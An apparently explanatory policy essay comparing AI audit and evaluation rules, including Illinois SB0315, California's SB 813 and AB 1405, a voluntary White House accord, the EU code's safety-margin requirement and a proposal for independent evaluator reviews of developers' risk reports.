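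Auditing a company's compliance is different from testing its model. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the law as requiring each large developer to write and publish its own framework for assessing catastrophic risk. An auditor might find in 2028 that a company had followed its framework perfectly, even though the framework relied on a saturated test.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. CIO Dive reports that one of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. The other, whose text appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. These organizations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.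 The law explicitly doesn't require developers to hire one.

Legislators weakened SB 813 before they passed it. An early version would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved organisation had certified their model. A later one would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence. This gives developers less reason to seek certification, but also less reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Legislators also changed the definition of an audit, from a check of whether a model met minimum requirements for safety and reliability in an earlier draft to a check of a company's internal controls and processes in the final law.

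The White House accord of September 2026 has the most prominent signatories but is the least binding. It is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company for breaking its pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

The EU code again provides the most guidance on uncertainty. It requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide how much risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible errors in the assessment, such as weak elicitation, and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. However, this requirement applies to developers and does not specify how outside evaluators should report a range. SB 813 does not address how to express uncertainty.

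A proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026 would address the problem more directly. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft of the bill, quotes the proposal at length. Developers would have to give an independent evaluator their full risk reports and access to their most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review of the information, reasoning and redactions, and say whether it disagreed with the stated level of risk. Such a review would closely resemble METR's, and would let an evaluator report that a conclusion was probably right but poorly supported.

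California's agency could do something similar without a new law. SB 813 requires it to consider existing standards when it writes its criteria, and to set up a procedure for removing organisations that make material misrepresentations in audit reports. The agency could require auditors to give error ranges and state what they could not test. It could also count it as a misrepresentation if an auditor claimed to have ruled out a capability after only a weak test.
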